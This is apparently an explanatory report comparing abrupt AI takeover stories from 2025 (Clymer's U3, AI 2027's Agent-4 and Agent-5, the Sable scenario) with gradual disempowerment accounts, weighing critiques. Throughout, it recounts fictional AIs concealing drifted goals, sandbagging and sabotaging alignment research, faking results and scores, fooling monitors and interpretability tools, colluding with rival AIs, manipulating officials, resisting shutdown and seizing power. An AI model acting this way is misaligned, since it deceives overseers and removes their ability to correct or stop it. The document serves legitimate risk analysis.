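# Abrupt AI takeover stories and gradual disempowerment stories from 2025: how they differ, what warnings they predict and what would help

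## Two ways of losing control to AI

AI safety researchers use the term "loss of control" for a future in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI (systems such as ChatGPT that handle many kinds of task), Bengio and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Such scenarios are hypothetical, and experts disagree widely about them. Some think they are implausible because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others take seriously the possibility of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

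Writers describe two ways humanity could lose control to AI. In an abrupt takeover, AI systems deliberately take decisive power over humanity, against human wishes, within months or a few years. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over economies, cultures and states step by step as AI replaces them, without any human or AI needing to coordinate a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named this second route and developed it into a full argument. In an example from an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, a company's board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. The board keeps its legal authority but can hardly use it without hurting the company.

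The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment" in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, including access to food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales was writing about takeover, but his terms also fit gradual disempowerment. Disenfranchisement can happen without incapacitation, since people might live comfortably and still have no say in where their civilisation goes.

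### Four terms

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers or users intended. This can happen without malice, because developers do not write a modern system's goals line by line. They train the system until it scores well, but the score may capture their intention badly, or the system may learn the wrong lesson. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

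An AI system is scheming when it hides its goals from its overseers so that it can pursue them later. Developers can correct a misaligned system that fails openly, but a scheming one passes their tests. In the earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Bengio and colleagues use the word slightly more broadly, to mean achieving goals by evading human oversight, and add that it doesn't imply the system is sentient.

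Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, before or without public release. It matters because a company can use its most capable system for its own software and research before outsiders know what the system can do.

The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer recover control, whether or not they have noticed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery in Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. Responders still have work to do as long as recovery is possible. After that, the outcome lasts indefinitely, though it need not be extinction and could range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

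### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems "behave in ways that actively undermine human control", for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose decisions are "too opaque, complex, or fast to allow for or incentivise meaningful oversight". People may also stop checking the systems because they trust them and nothing obliges them to check. Competition may lead a firm or government to delegate more than it would like.

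The 2026 edition keeps the distinction but moves it to a footnote. Bengio and colleagues say there that their chapter concerns active loss of control. They describe the passive kind as one in which, as AI use spreads, people rely on it too much for decisions or other important functions of society, which undermines human control. They cover part of that subject in a separate chapter on human autonomy. Researchers still focus mostly on the active kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the distinction but concentrates on systems that seek power without any human intending it, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That is a fair reason to start there, but it leaves open whether recovering from a dependence that builds up over decades would be any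 easier. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could also become effectively irreversible.

The distinction between active and passive loss of control is about whether AI systems work against oversight, while the distinction between abrupt and gradual is about how fast people lose control. The two match only roughly, because an AI system could in principle undermine its overseers over many years. Gradual disempowerment also involves more than a failure to check AI decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence partly because economies and states no longer need their work, and careful auditing of each decision would not change that.

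Bales mentions a separate route to disempowerment, not covered here, in which one group uses AI systems to take power from everyone else. The people who lost power might notice little difference from losing control to AI, but some humans would still be in control.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

The contrast between a slow and a sudden loss of control predates the 2025 stories. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described both in a short essay, *What failure looks like* (2019). He began by saying that failure would probably not look like the stock image of a powerful, malicious AI system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

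His account of a slow loss of control starts from a limit of trial and error, which works only for goals people can measure over short periods. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. But if a friend wants to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would serve the kind of society he hopes for, the friend has no similar way to measure success. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it widens the gap between what people can measure and what they care about.

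In Christiano's account, societies would try to steer this power with proxies, which would eventually stop tracking what they were meant to measure. Companies maximise profit, which eventually means manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. For a while people notice and patch the measures, but the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to repair. The repairs are then also left to machine trial and error, guided by another measurable target. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people do get richer, and thoughtful observers disagree in good faith about whether anything has gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and doubted that there would be any single point at which a consensus recognised the failure.

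The second half of the essay concerns systems that seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of possible behaviors and keeps whatever scores well. A system that sought influence for its own ends would also score well, because performing well is how it would gain influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. They might be common, because many different goals lead to influence-seeking while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems little by little, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If influence-seekers did get through, developers would struggle to remove them, because any test of whether a system seems well-behaved favors the systems that are best at appearing that way.

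At first these systems earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. Christiano suggested that people who deal promptly with every small failure may never get the medium-sized warning that would move them to act on the large one. Dependence on automation grows until society could not recover if many systems failed together. After that, an influence-seeking system has no reason to keep behaving well, and a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures, which Christiano called "going out with a bang". In a bloodless version, military leaders issue an order, find it ignored, and discover that their means of responding have the same fault.

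The whimper and the bang are better read as two stages of one history than as rival predictions, because the breakdown arises from a world that people have already partly lost control of. Christiano also allowed that with fast enough progress his expectations would move back towards the stock image, with the same problems playing out inside one AI laboratory rather than across the world. The abrupt stories of 2025 begin inside such a laboratory.

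Unlike the later writers on gradual loss, he assumes in both halves of his essay that researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. If they are right, gradual loss of control could still happen after researchers solve the technical problem behind abrupt loss.

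### Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative risks

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a different distinction, between decisive and accumulative risks. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the decisive hypothesis, AI brings this about through an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and takes the world's resources to do it. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large effect.

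Her example, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fake content has polluted public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, riots follow, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

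The accumulative risk story ends with civilisation and its AI systems both broken down, and no AI in control. Later authors tend to overlook this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment in one class because both involve many agents and lack a single defining event. The grouping makes sense as a description of causes, but the endings are quite different. Under gradual disempowerment, an economy that had stopped serving people might still run very smoothly, and an observer who watched only for blackouts and market crashes would notice nothing wrong.

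Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The example supports her claim about how fast a shock can spread, but it is much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, which is what makes a risk existential.

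### Four accounts from 2025

This report compares four accounts from 2025. Joshua Clymer's story and the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describe abrupt takeovers. A paper by Kulveit and colleagues describes a gradual loss of control, as does the work of Rudolf Laine and Luke Drago, which includes Laine's imagined history to 2040 and their joint essays, "The Intelligence Curse". All four explain how one step leads to the next in enough detail for a reader to identify the assumptions they depend on. The accounts in each pair also differ. Clymer's whole story takes two years, while the takeover in *AI 2027* passes through government and the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue in general terms, whereas Laine gives dates and events.

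Scenarios like these are tools for reasoning, and it is a mistake to read them as forecasts unless their authors present them that way. Christiano wrote of his own scenario that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." For example, a story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true as told. One commenter on his essay also worried that readers remember a vivid story about a single risk so well that they come to think it is the main or only one.

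A detailed story gives critics more specific claims to dispute than a general warning that AI might erode human control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe harmful trends reinforcing each other until they end in catastrophe, but leave out the reactions that might check them. He argues that people have often resisted and redirected technology in the past. Christiano's essay does include resistance, from populist reform movements and states that try to slow down, and it explains why they fail. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing economic power to sway both governments and public opinion. Whether that answer is good enough is one of the main disputes about the gradual accounts.

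## Joshua Clymer's story of a takeover in two years

In February 2025 Joshua Clymer published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a short story that runs from that month to January 2027, with an epilogue set around 2031. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduces him as a technical AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. Clymer says at the outset that the story is "not a prediction", and he did not expect AI progress to be as fast or as hard to tame as he portrays it. He calls the story his worst nightmare, drawn from the futures he considers both devastating and "disturbingly plausible". Nearly all of his dates have now passed without the war or epidemic he describes, but that mostly counts against the story's speed, which he never defended.

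### From coding assistant to control of the company

OpenEye, a fictional AI company, releases a model called U2 in February 2025. U2 can operate a computer, but it is still a specialised tool. OpenEye trains its successor, U3, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts thousands of programming and mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to good answers. As the models improve, they write harder problems for their own training. The cost of a training run rises from $10 million to $100 million over the first half of 2025.

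By October 2025, U3 writes almost all of OpenEye's code. Researchers still decide which ideas to pursue, because U3 is bad at telling which are good. They train it to forecast events, and then to predict the result of every machine learning experiment on record, until its advice sounds like that of their best colleagues. Soon U3 starts most experiments on its own initiative, and employees skim at most about 1% of them.

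The researchers know that U3 can misbehave. Early versions fake impressive graphs and tamper with the machines that compute their scores. Training this out takes several months, and some staff suspect that U3 has only learned to behave while they are watching. They can't check by reading its reasoning. Earlier models reasoned in written words, called a chain of thought, but the text became unmanageable on complex tasks, so OpenEye trained U3 to think in strings of numbers. The available tools can extract only an occasional vague idea from those numbers.

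Meanwhile, U3's goals drift. U3 starts with a friendly, ethical character learned from the internet, and training for high scores turns this into a desire for reward. U3 also reflects on instructions such as being an ethical employee, notices tensions in them and revises its values repeatedly until they no longer resemble the originals. It keeps quiet about this because OpenEye would train away anything it disclosed. The company's lie detectors raise no alarm. OpenEye's closest domestic competitors are four months behind, so nobody wants to stop and investigate.

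At first, U3 is about as good as a top researcher working at ten times human speed, and OpenEye runs the equivalent of a thousand copies. Within a few weeks, U3 improves its own design enough to work at 20 times human speed, and a few weeks later it reaches 100 times. Its speed eventually levels off at around 1,000 times.

In March 2026 U3 takes over the computers in OpenEye's data centres. It estimates that people would need nearly six months to remove it. Other copies of U3 are supposed to report any betrayal, but they side with it. U3 now controls the outcome of every experiment, so it makes promising methods of reading an AI's thoughts look worthless and flawed ones look like breakthroughs. It also lets a spy steal a copy of itself. Within months U3 is running in the data centres of Israel, China and Russia, and it gets onto the internet from a carelessly secured Russian server. It earns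 money from remote jobs, trading and scams, and spends the money on hidden clusters with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a leading AI chip of the time.

Clymer writes at this point that "while the war has hardly begun, humanity has already lost."

### War, disease and the survivors

In the rest of the story, U3 turns control of computers into control of the physical world. It uses forged intelligence to convince the United States and China that each is about to attack the other, and starts a war in mid-2026 with a faked military order. Within two weeks both sides have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 had hoped for a nuclear war, but officials are suspicious of how the conflict began, and it does not become nuclear.

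Engineered diseases then appear in cities around the world. U3 offers governments vaccines and resistant crops in return for surrender, and Russia accepts. Other states fight on, but they have lost the experts who could repair or replace their weapons. U3 has prepared hidden industrial bases, staffed by recruits it watches constantly. By January 2027, only 3% of the world's population is alive.

By 2031 robots outnumber human workers, and U3 could kill all the surviving humans. It keeps them alive because "a grain of morality" remains from its early training and because doing so takes few resources. They live under glass domes with gardens and robot servants, and they can see rockets leaving but will never find out why. In Bales's terms, they have recovered from incapacitation but not from disenfranchisement.

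### What the plot depends on

U3 has to improve very quickly, because competitors are four months behind and would otherwise have time to build systems of similar strength. Computing power is the scarce resource at OpenEye in Clymer's story, yet U3 gets its largest gains from better software within weeks. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* questions whether adding researchers speeds up science this much. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without any clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. Article counts are a poor measure of useful research, and software experiments are quicker than most laboratory work. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that a hundredfold increase in thinking would speed up progress by nearly as much.

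U3 also has to be dominant, though it doesn't need a monopoly. Rival AI systems exist throughout the story, and some are aligned with their makers' intentions. U3 replaces some of these with imitations that share its goals and leaves the best-defended ones alone. The story depends more on U3's copies staying united. The monitors inside OpenEye, the stolen copies in foreign data centres and the hidden clusters all have the same goals and trust one another. But U3's values changed beyond recognition while it worked in one company. If the copies in Moscow and Beijing had kept changing in different directions, they would have had reasons to compete and perhaps to expose each other.

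So the goals must first drift and then hold steady. Some of OpenEye's staff worry about a "ratcheting effect", which a simple model can illustrate. If each step of reasoning has a small chance p of turning aligned goals into misaligned ones, and misaligned goals never turn back, the chance that the goals are still aligned after n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls towards zero however small p is. With p at 0.1%, the chance is about 37% after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000. But if training also corrects misaligned goals with chance q at each step, the long-run probability of misalignment is p/(p + q), which is only about 9% with q at 1%. The argument therefore depends on Clymer's assumption that training cannot correct goals the system conceals. Clymer adds that OpenEye preserves U3's ambitions by copying its memories from each version to the next.

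Finally, OpenEye has to trust evidence that U3 controls. Before March 2026, an independent team could in principle have repeated the safety experiments on separate computers. After that, the company has no trustworthy measurements of its own, and the only warnings come from rival systems, one of which accuses U3 of being misaligned. Government officials ignore these warnings because companies that are behind have an incentive to call the leader reckless.

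Outside the company, a presidential order in February 2026 bans "human-competitive AI" without appropriate safeguards and assigns government employees to training runs. OpenEye sells an assistant called Nova that can replace nearly all knowledge workers, and 5% of employees at major software companies lose their jobs in the month after its release. In April, 10,000 people protest in Washington. The United States and China also agree to limit the deployment of AI much more capable than Nova.

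None of this changes U3's course. Without Nova, the layoffs and the protest, U3 would lose some of the income it earns from remote work, and some cover, because its laboratory staff are already used to taking instructions from an AI. Clymer's reason is that U3 can't wait for chief executives to put it at the centre of the economy or for heads of state to put it in their armies. The AI in *AI 2027* takes that longer route. Competition between companies and between states matters in Clymer's story mainly because it discourages everyone from slowing down.

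Clymer claims that humanity has lost before the war begins, which would put the point of no return inside a data centre in early 2026, without the public knowing. The later plot doesn't fully support this claim. U3 thinks the world's militaries might still crush its new industry, and it starts the war to improve its odds. This suggests that U3 is in a very strong position but that humanity could still recover, with enormous losses.

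### The Sable scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, tell a similar story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). In SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable also reasons in numbers, and overnight its thinking changes so much that Galvanic's monitors no longer recognise plans to escape. It arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will build its plans into every later copy. AI in Context's comparison of the book with its own retelling quotes passages in which Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention. Days later Galvanic releases it to corporate customers,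 whose copies begin to coordinate.

Unlike U3, Sable leaves most of humanity alive at first. It can't yet maintain data centres without people, so it engineers a disease that leaves them dependent on it for cures. Every AI chip in the world goes to that work, and robots replace workers who have died. Sable is also more cautious about changing itself, because further training could alter its goals. After three years, it finally understands its own mind well enough to make itself much smarter while keeping those goals. Humanity then dies out, perhaps as a side effect of Sable's industry. U3 goes through repeated redesigns without facing this problem of keeping its goals. Like Clymer, Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as illustration, but they do predict that humanity will lose if developers keep racing to build superhuman AI.

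### Objections to a fast seizure

Just after declaring that humanity has lost, Clymer says he found the next part hard to write. He was 22, had not studied biology seriously since high school, and was trying to plan a war as a superintelligence would. He says his guesses are "probably wildly off". He asks readers who think the experiments would take too long, or that governments would respond differently, to remember that the AI he describes is far more capable than a blogger writing on a Sunday afternoon. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the chess program Stockfish, which will predictably beat a human even though nobody can predict its moves.

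This is a fair answer to anyone who concludes from a flaw in one step that there is no danger. It is less convincing when the objection is about how long things take, since a chess program never has to wait for a laboratory result. *Contra EY*, an essay arguing against Yudkowsky, uses the fastest engineering projects on record as a guide. The aircraft Spirit of St. Louis took 60 days to design and build, a wartime jet took 143 days, and the first nuclear submarine took 3.2 years. Faster thinking would shorten the design work, but much of the building and testing would remain.

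Clymer accepts part of this. Many of U3's experiments take days, and he calls these delays its biggest bottleneck. U3 gets around them by running thousands of tests in parallel and simulating others. In about four months it finishes work that researchers in 2024 had expected to take at least a decade. That four-month figure is probably the least believable in the story, because parallel testing doesn't help much when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, and simulations still have to be checked against real measurements.

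A longer delay wouldn't rule out a takeover, as Sable's three years show. But U3 is in a hurry because its rivals are getting stronger. If the laboratory work took two years, the rivals would have time to catch up, and people would have longer to notice that something was wrong.

A commenter on Clymer's story objected that a sudden pandemic would make people suspect AI and an enraged public would destroy it. In the story, governments do arrange an emergency treaty, order lockdowns and bomb U3's bases, but by then U3 has compromised their intelligence and communications. The commenter also doubted that 3% of humanity could keep the necessary industry running. That objection is harder to answer. In August 2026 humans still outnumber robots by a million to one, and robots do not outnumber human workers until 2031. For more than four years, U3 would depend on a small number of frightened people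 and on chips whose supply chains it had destroyed. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by having Sable keep most people alive.

Other critics doubt that an AI could jump from harmless to unstoppable. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between AI too weak to resist control and AI too strong to stop. They compare future systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world either. They argue that AI systems would spend time in that middle range, where developers would find and fix problems as they have with successive chatbots. All three critics run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer, but developers have in fact fixed problems this way.

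Clymer's story does include a middle period in which developers fix problems. OpenEye sees U3 cheating and trains the cheating away, while U3's underlying goals keep changing unseen. Repeated correction works on faults that people can detect. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone can suspect hidden malice behind good behaviour, just as one could suspect a colleague's home-made biscuits of being poisoned, but that the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence. The story does contain some evidence, because U3 had already faked results and tampered with its scores. That would justify distrust, but it would not show that U3 wanted to take over.

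The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, has a related complaint about Sable. It becomes much smarter by running on more chips at once, an ability he calls a deus ex machina in his review on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that this unexplained invention replaces a world of many competing systems, improving over years, with one system that turns dangerous overnight. AI in Context, a video project of 80,000 Hours, dropped the invention from its own version to show that a similar story could happen without major breakthroughs. In that version, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. Clymer doesn't need the invention either, but U3's rise from 10 to 100 times human speed within weeks has much the same effect.

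In *AI 2027*, the leading AI covers the land with factories by 2030 and then releases biological weapons. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defenders would have powerful AI too. If the strongest system can do that, he says, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, lamps and sensors. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Such defences would not have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly.

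Buterin's argument is weaker against Clymer's plot. He says his biological points do not cover the type of organism U3 builds, though he thinks defences against it are possible. His defences also work only if the attacker cannot hack them, and U3 is already inside the data centres of several major powers. U3 also has less reason to hold back, because its rivals would grow stronger while it waited. Physical work is slow, which makes U3's four-month weapons programme hard to believe, but also means that the world of mid-2026 has had little time to install filters and sensors. Buterin says his case gets stronger the longer AI takes to arrive.

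Researchers disagree about how close behind the leader the defenders would have to be. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the clean strike in his own scenario, but thought that aligned systems six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned system. Tom Davidson replied there that building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years, so a six-month gap seemed fine. In Clymer's story, OpenEye's closest competitors are four months behind, and some of their systems are aligned. On Davidson's view, those systems should be close enough to mount a defence, as long as someone with the power to build it believed their warnings.

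## AI 2027's race ending: a takeover that passes through government and the economy

U3 seizes its company's data centres and then goes to war with everyone else. A more patient AI might not need to seize anything. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the AI wins over the United States government mainly by giving it good advice, and waits until 2030 to kill people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a top competitive forecaster. They and their colleagues started from 2025 and worked out what would happen next, one period at a time, then discarded the draft and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed for predictive accuracy, unlike Clymer, who did not stand by his dates. They wrote the "race" ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them.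 They added the "slowdown" ending later to show a more hopeful path from the same starting point.

### Automated research inside OpenBrain

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is building the world's largest data centres in late 2025 and uses its best models to speed up AI research. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. AI 2027 tracks this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, including the time experiments take to run.

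| Date in the story | Leading system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | about 50 |

Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, so making algorithmic progress 10 times faster makes overall progress only about five times faster. Adding research labor also brings steeply diminishing returns. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, which equals 15 million people in hours of work. Yet algorithmic progress is only 50 times faster, because there aren't enough chips to run all the experiments. The scenario therefore allows for some of the doubt about whether adding researchers speeds up science. It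 still fits a year of algorithmic progress into a week, though AI 2027 predicts that this pace will soon run into limits.

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. China still trails after the theft, but by late summer the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. From then on, that gap is the main argument against slowing down.

From March 2027, OpenBrain's models, like U3, can think in long lists of numbers instead of words. These lists may carry over a thousand times more information than written text. When they wrote the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that had built this into its best models. They say that if the first systems to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be more optimistic. Much of the plot therefore depends on an engineering choice, although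 companies could lose readable reasoning in other ways, for example by training a model's written thoughts to look nice.

Agent-3's training rewards success at difficult tasks, and it rewards honesty only where OpenBrain can check. Agent-3 learns to tell its overseers what they want to hear, but it doesn't plot against them. Agent-4 gets far more of this training and ends up wanting to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, with almost no concern for what people want. Individual copies don't mind being switched off, which happens constantly, but the collective tries to preserve itself much as human organisations do. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design its own successor as long as it seems trustworthy.

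### The leaked memo and the 6–4 vote

OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to test Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when random noise disturbs its workings. Noise normally makes a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. But the probes are known to give false alarms, and nobody finds direct proof. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that scheming like this would go unnoticed, in which case real developers would get even less warning.

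The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. Worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead.

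The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little and adjusts its written rules, which removes the warning signs but doesn't change its goals.

In Clymer's story, officials hear warnings mainly from rival companies and dismiss them as self-interested. In *AI 2027*, the warning comes from OpenBrain's own staff and reaches the press, Congress and the people who can act on it. If two committee members had voted differently, the decision would have been reversed. The committee fails because it wants proof before it will accept a loss that is certain, and the quick fixes then remove the best evidence it will ever have.

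### Why Agent-5 declines an early coup

Like its developers before it, Agent-4 now has to work out how to build a smarter system that shares its goals. It does this by learning to understand neural networks well enough to rewrite much of its own network as readable code. It can do most of the research openly, because aligning a successor to Agent-4 looks very much like aligning it to OpenBrain's rules. In November 2027 it produces Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

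Agent-5 starts with office politics at OpenBrain. It has access to the company's emails and messages, knows what evidence would alarm the Oversight Committee, and makes sure that none appears. It builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts that works correctly in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. China, frightened by the case that the AIs are misaligned, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America shouldn't stop while it is winning, and he agrees.

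In December Agent-5 becomes available to senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day, and those who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. Agent-5 slants its advice slightly and arranges favours between politicians. It breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is hard to accept, because a typical lobbyist could not keep every piece of damaging evidence from a committee set up to look for it. But Agent-5 doesn't have to change many minds, because the committee has already decided that the system is probably safe and the government already wants to beat China.

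By this time Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but it prefers to wait because people could probably still "pull the plug", and they have nuclear weapons and far more physical power than it does. It wants the resources of space, and setting out a few years late would forfeit only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a coup now would succeed with probability p, a patient takeover would succeed with probability q, and the delay would forfeit a fraction d of the resources. Waiting is better whenever q(1 − d) is greater than p. If d were one in a million, raising the probability of success from 95% to 95.001% would justify the delay.

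This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI whose chances get worse with time. U3 attacks quickly because its rivals are catching up, and a system that expected its developers to replace it might also risk acting early. Agent-5 can wait because it is designing its own successor and its one serious rival turns out to be willing to make a deal.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was "probably the last month" in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. GDP is rising fast that month, politics has become friendlier, and people are enjoying many new apps, so nothing looks like a defeat. The killing comes about two and a half years later.

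People still have the physical means to stop Agent-5 at that point, since the robot factories do not exist yet. But the officials who would have to give the order depend on Agent-5 for information and would feel lost without it. The exact month when people lose control is debatable, because a stubborn president could presumably still order a shutdown in the spring of 2028, but it is much harder to argue that they keep control until the violence starts.

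### The robot economy, the treaty and the killing

OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, after a safety study shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. The study is correct, but it doesn't address whether Agent-5 has malicious plans of its own. By the middle of the year people are losing their jobs, and Agent-5's copies in government manage the change so well that people are happy to be replaced. People now joke about the AI safety community because the disasters it predicted have not happened.

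Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and DeepCent's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive the usual rules. Displaced workers move there for very high pay and build factories, following instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month, roughly the number of cars the United States makes in a month.

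AI 2027 bases this pace on a few comparisons. The world economy takes about twenty years to double, but a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. In the story, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would cut the doubling time to seven or eight months. AI 2027 models this on the conversion of civilian factories in the Second World War, at about five times the speed, which it calls a guess. Such fast growth is still easier to believe than U3's secret industry, because the zones start with existing factories, willing workers and trillions of dollars of investment.

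By 2029 both countries are heavily armed, and they sign a treaty to end the buildup and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be that both nations flourish. International monitors watch as America replaces the chips running Agent-5. The two AIs use the treaty to deceive the humans and to strike a real bargain with each other. DeepCent's system is also misaligned, and it had recognised early in 2028 what Agent-5 was doing. Both AIs prefer sharing the gains to fighting, and Consensus-1 inherits goals from each of them.

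In 2029, most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and most people either receive a luxurious basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs. Their situation is close to relative disempowerment. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but people trust them more with each week that passes without incident. Consensus-1 waits to act because it is still getting stronger.

By early 2030, robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean. Governments let Consensus-1 expand into areas where people live, and for about three months it builds around them. In mid-2030, when the remaining people get in its way, it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

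### The slowdown ending and who rules afterwards

In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. It also adds several dozen outside researchers to its alignment team, making the team about five times larger. The team isolates older versions of Agent-4 and asks each the same detailed questions about its research. Their answers contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain's leaders enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

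Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, and OpenBrain does not train those thoughts to look good. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts and would notice any serious plotting. Researchers use it to try out many training methods and see which goals each one produces. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned. Its successors reach superintelligence in April, although by then the AIs are writing most of the safety tests.

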